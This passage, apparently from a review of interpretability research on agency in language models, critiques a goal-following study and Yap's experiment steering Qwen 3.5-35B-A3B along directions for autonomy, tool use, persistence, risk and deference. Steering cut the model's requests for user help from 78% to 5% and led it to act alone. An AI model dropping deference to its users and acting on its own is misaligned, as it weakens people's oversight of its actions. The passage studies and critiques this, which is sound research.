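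This experiment uses "goal" in a modest sense because the user supplies the steps. The heads show how the model follows a plan, not what it would pursue without one. Sen Sharma and colleagues note that models of this size do not reliably keep to a step when something unexpected gets in the way. Someone who wants a green lawn finds another way to water it when the sprinkler breaks, and such persistence is better evidence of a goal than a representation of the next step.

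### A disposition to act

Yap also looked for agency inside a model, but in a different sense, by steering Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, along five directions meant to control autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, attitude to risk, and deference to the user. The model worked through 50 scenarios in which it could search the web, run code, use files or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were requests for help. Adding the autonomy direction reduced that share to 5% and raised the share that ran code from zero to 48%.

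All five directions made the model ask for help less often, so Yap concludes that the five traits lie mostly on a single agency axis that runs from deferring to the user to acting alone. This axis describes behaviour rather than a single direction in the activations, where the five directions are nearly at right angles to one another.

The way Yap measured autonomy makes the axis look stronger than it is. A run counted as autonomous if the model never asked the user anything, and as deferential if it did, so each score determines the other. Even a model that did nothing counted as autonomous. The directions for persistence and risk had the largest effects on the autonomy score, but they mostly stopped the model from asking for help without making it do anything else. The evidence for a shared tendency to act is better for the other three directions, which also increased the number of searches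 and other actions.

Probes for risk and tool use predicted those traits from the same layer with almost the same accuracy, but only the tool-use direction made the model do more. The risk probe's pattern predicts a trait without giving control over it, and the grid-world maps could be patterns of the same kind.

A model can be disposed to act without understanding agents or pursuing a goal. It could stop asking the user for help, for example, without any change in what it knows about the user's beliefs and desires. When steered along the tool-use direction, the model made more than three times as many tool calls as usual, 88% of them web searches, but Yap counted the calls without checking whether they helped with the task. The tools also returned replies prepared in advance. Researchers could test whether the steered model was pursuing a goal by making the searches useless and seeing whether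 it stopped searching.
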